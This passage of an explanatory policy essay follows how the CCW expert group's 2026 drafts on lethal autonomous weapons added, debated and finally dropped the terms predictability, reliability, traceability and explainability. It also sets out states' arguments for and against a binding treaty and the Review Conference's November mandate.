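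Campaigners quickly objected to the change. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore the passage, arguing that all four qualities were essential to meaningful human control. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in that January consultation made the same complaint. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, suggested that if the words could not return to their old place, the chair could put them in a paragraph about understanding a weapon's effects.

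The words reappeared in the draft that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026, which dealt with predictability in two places. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function.

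Paragraph 32 would have applied each time a weapon was used, so it could have ruled out a weapon in one place and allowed it in another. Paragraph 39(c) was about the weapon itself, and engineers would have had to meet it before any commander received the drone. The ICRC argued that together the two paragraphs put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

The ICRC called the July draft a strong basis for negotiations but wanted to add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which an earlier draft had included, would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would reduce the need for prediction and explanation, because a tank remains a military object, unlike a bus that briefly carries soldiers.

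### How much predictability is enough

When delegates debated the clause on 2 September, several who accepted the four terms wanted to soften them. According to other speakers in the United Nations transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France had proposed putting "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported the idea. Australia said that what mattered was whether a system was predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. Singapore noted that other delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what standard the clause would set.

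No weapon is perfectly predictable, so the clause needs a qualifier to be achievable, but the qualifier leaves the question from the Emirates unanswered. Suppose a drone views 200 civilian vehicles on each mission. One state considers a false-alarm rate of 1% per vehicle adequate, and another insists on 0.1%. The chance of at least one false alarm per mission is 87% for the first state's drone (1 − 0.99^200) and 18% for the second's. Both states could sincerely report that their drones are adequately predictable.

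A single acceptable rate for all weapons would be no better, because what is acceptable over a minefield at sea differs from what is acceptable on a road full of buses. States could instead agree to record the rate they accepted for each use and the tests that supported it. Each state would still make its own judgement, but its investigators would have a record to check.

Britain said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. It proposed requiring systems to be sufficiently predictable, and explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using them. It wanted to drop "traceable" because it considered tracing a system's data and decision logic closely related to explaining the system.

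The first British point is sound and is a good reason to define the terms. The second is weaker, because investigators can use records to find out who changed a drone's settings even if nobody can explain the network's scores. A fluent explanation is also of little use to them if nobody kept the data.

Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Peru and Mexico also supported them. Ukraine, which uses AI-guided weapons in combat every day, defended predictability and reliability as common sense, because any responsible commander wants a weapon with both. Its support is significant because a state fighting for survival might be expected to resist such requirements, as William Boothby predicted.

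Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, offered a way round the dispute. It argued that predictability is already implicit in IHL, because nobody can weigh civilian harm or take precautions without foreseeing an attack's effects. Since states disagreed about the labels, it proposed putting the substance elsewhere:

| Term | Where Utrecht found or wanted its substance |
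|---|---|
| Predictability | The ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated |
| Reliability | The paragraphs on stable performance, testing and bias |
| Explainability | The requirements that people can understand a weapon's use, effects, capabilities and limitations |
| Traceability | A new sentence on keeping records, such as operational logs, that allow states to review how the weapon functioned |

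The proposal was sensible because it turned abstract qualities into duties that someone could carry out. A ministry that is unsure whether a drone is "traceable" can still check whether it kept the drone's logs. The proposal also showed that traceability was the term the draft most needed to keep, because no other paragraph covered it.

A neighbouring clause on testing raised a similar issue. Utrecht objected that the latest wording no longer mentioned "variable" environments, so a state could satisfy it by testing in a narrow range of conditions. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted simulations to be realistic. Britain thought simulation should be required only where other evidence could not establish how a weapon would perform. For a recognition system trained on summer farmland, the choice of test conditions could affect civilians more than any of the four disputed words.

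### The last two days

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. It kept "predictable" and "traceable", put "adequately" before "reliable", and left out "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed terms in IHL, and said that the new draft clarified what they meant in this context. The chair also changed the opening of the paragraph so that states would have to ensure only that people could understand the weapons. The earlier wording would have required states to ensure that people did understand them, which is hard to guarantee.

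According to a United Nations transcript, the United States said that afternoon that it would prefer to delete the clause. It was comfortable with most of the ideas in this part of the draft but wanted a clearer link between each measure and compliance with IHL. It also had a more basic concern about the clause's terminology. Israel supported deletion and objected particularly to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Turkey asked for a qualifier before "predictable", arguing that absolute predictability is unrealistic for a learning system and that no one could guarantee it for a human operator either.

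Seven states then defended the clause. Pakistan replied to Turkey that nobody was asking for absolute predictability and that qualifiers were acceptable, but it did not see how states could hold anyone accountable without traceability. Switzerland asked how an attacker could estimate civilian harm from a system whose effects it could not predict. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the clause, and several were willing to change its wording.

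The American position can be reasonable even though "traceable" and "reliable" are among the Pentagon's own AI principles. A government can revise its own principles, and its officials decide what they mean, whereas other states could use the same words in an international instrument to accuse it of a violation. This difference is also the main argument for such an instrument, since a standard that only its author may interpret gives other states little assurance.

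A speaker from Nottingham University tried to address the complaint about what the terms meant by offering definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The definitions came with about a day left and did not cover how much traceability or predictability a weapon needed.

### The text adopted on 4 September

The GGE adopted its report by consensus the next evening. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version "removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability". The organization blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text.

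| Version | Wording on the four terms |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for use |
| 18 December 2025 | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| 7 July 2026 | All four terms, applied to the weapon's operation and functioning |
| 3 September 2026 | "Explainable" gone; the other three remain |
| 4 September 2026, adopted | None of the four |

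Some of the substance remains. The chair presented the report a week later at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances. In engineering terms, this requirement is closer to operational predictability than to explainability.

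Traceability did worse. Utrecht wanted to add a duty to keep logs to the paragraph on investigations, but the chair's draft of 3 September had already cut that paragraph to what the chair considered essential. Armed forces can still keep logs, and some will for their own reasons, but investigators of a mistaken strike cannot cite an agreed international duty to keep them.

The chair had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing law. Germany regretted the removal but joined the consensus, on the understanding that the issue would come up again in later negotiations.

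EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon as covering weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with resulting loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This makes it broad enough to include a drone sold as remotely piloted if the drone has an autonomous mode that could kill.

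EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, software that only analyses data could become part of an autonomous weapon because it can supply information to one. The software might then need a legal review, which states may not have intended. This could be an advantage for anyone worried about opaque software, since the model that misidentifies a target may run on a server far from the weapon that hits it.

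Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that "must" reflects only obligations each state already has, so the report creates no new ones. In the same statement, it ruled out any duty to share source code. Other states may read the text differently, but the report is a set of elements for a possible instrument and is not binding by itself.

### For and against a treaty

Russia argues that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. At the preparatory meeting it said it saw no convincing reason to introduce additional restrictions or bans in advance. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce war's harm to civilians. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

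The United States has long argued, similarly, that existing law is adequate and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. Its objections in Geneva were often about legal detail. For example, it said that some rules of war apply to every technology while others, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, apply only to particular ones. Both states also opposed a draft clause on reviewing a weapon again after major modifications, which Russia considered redundant and the United States said it could not accept.

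The best argument on this side is that vague rules can do harm. If a treaty required weapons to be "explainable" without defining the word, cautious states might give up a well-tested recogniser that makes fewer mistakes than its crews, while others might add a saliency map to a bad one and claim that it complied. Existing law already prohibits attacks whose effects cannot be limited, including attacks with weapons that have not been invented yet.

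Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave each state too much room for interpretation. Austria told the preparatory meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law and that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The differences between the American, British and Chinese standards support Austria's point about interpretation. For example, China's proposed ban would not cover a drone that learns in the field in ways its makers expected, but the Pentagon would have to retest that drone whenever learning changed how it operated.

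Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries in support. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026. But more than 50 of the CCW's 128 parties were not on Automated Decision Research's list, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block a mandate to negotiate.

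Many supporters accepted the September report mainly to keep the talks going. Norway said that the draft hardly reflected the ambitions it had brought to the talks, and that further weakening would make it hard to accept. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Requiring consensus predictably favours weaker wording, because states content with existing law lose less if the talks collapse than states that want strong wording, and so can hold out for longer.

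### The Review Conference

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. The ICRC wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027, and Austria wanted the parties to complete a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. JURIST reported that in November the parties instead told the GGE to draw up an instrument over the next two years and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding.

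The group now has to produce an instrument, which goes further than the discussion forum Russia had asked for. But delegates will be drafting it without knowing its legal form, which affects what wording they can accept. A state might agree in a political declaration that weapons "should" be traceable, but refuse the same word in a treaty. The qualifiers that divided delegates in September would also matter more in a treaty, because a state could face a formal accusation that its weapons were not "adequately" predictable.

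The four terms could return in later negotiations. Ireland said in September that it wanted the concepts kept so that later negotiators could take them up, and Chile called the text a starting point. Utrecht's approach may have a better chance of being accepted than the old list of adjectives, because governments could accept a duty to keep logs for a set period without agreeing on what "traceable" means. Even so, Israel's and Turkey's objections to the September drafts suggest that some governments will resist any duty that might expose how their weapons work.
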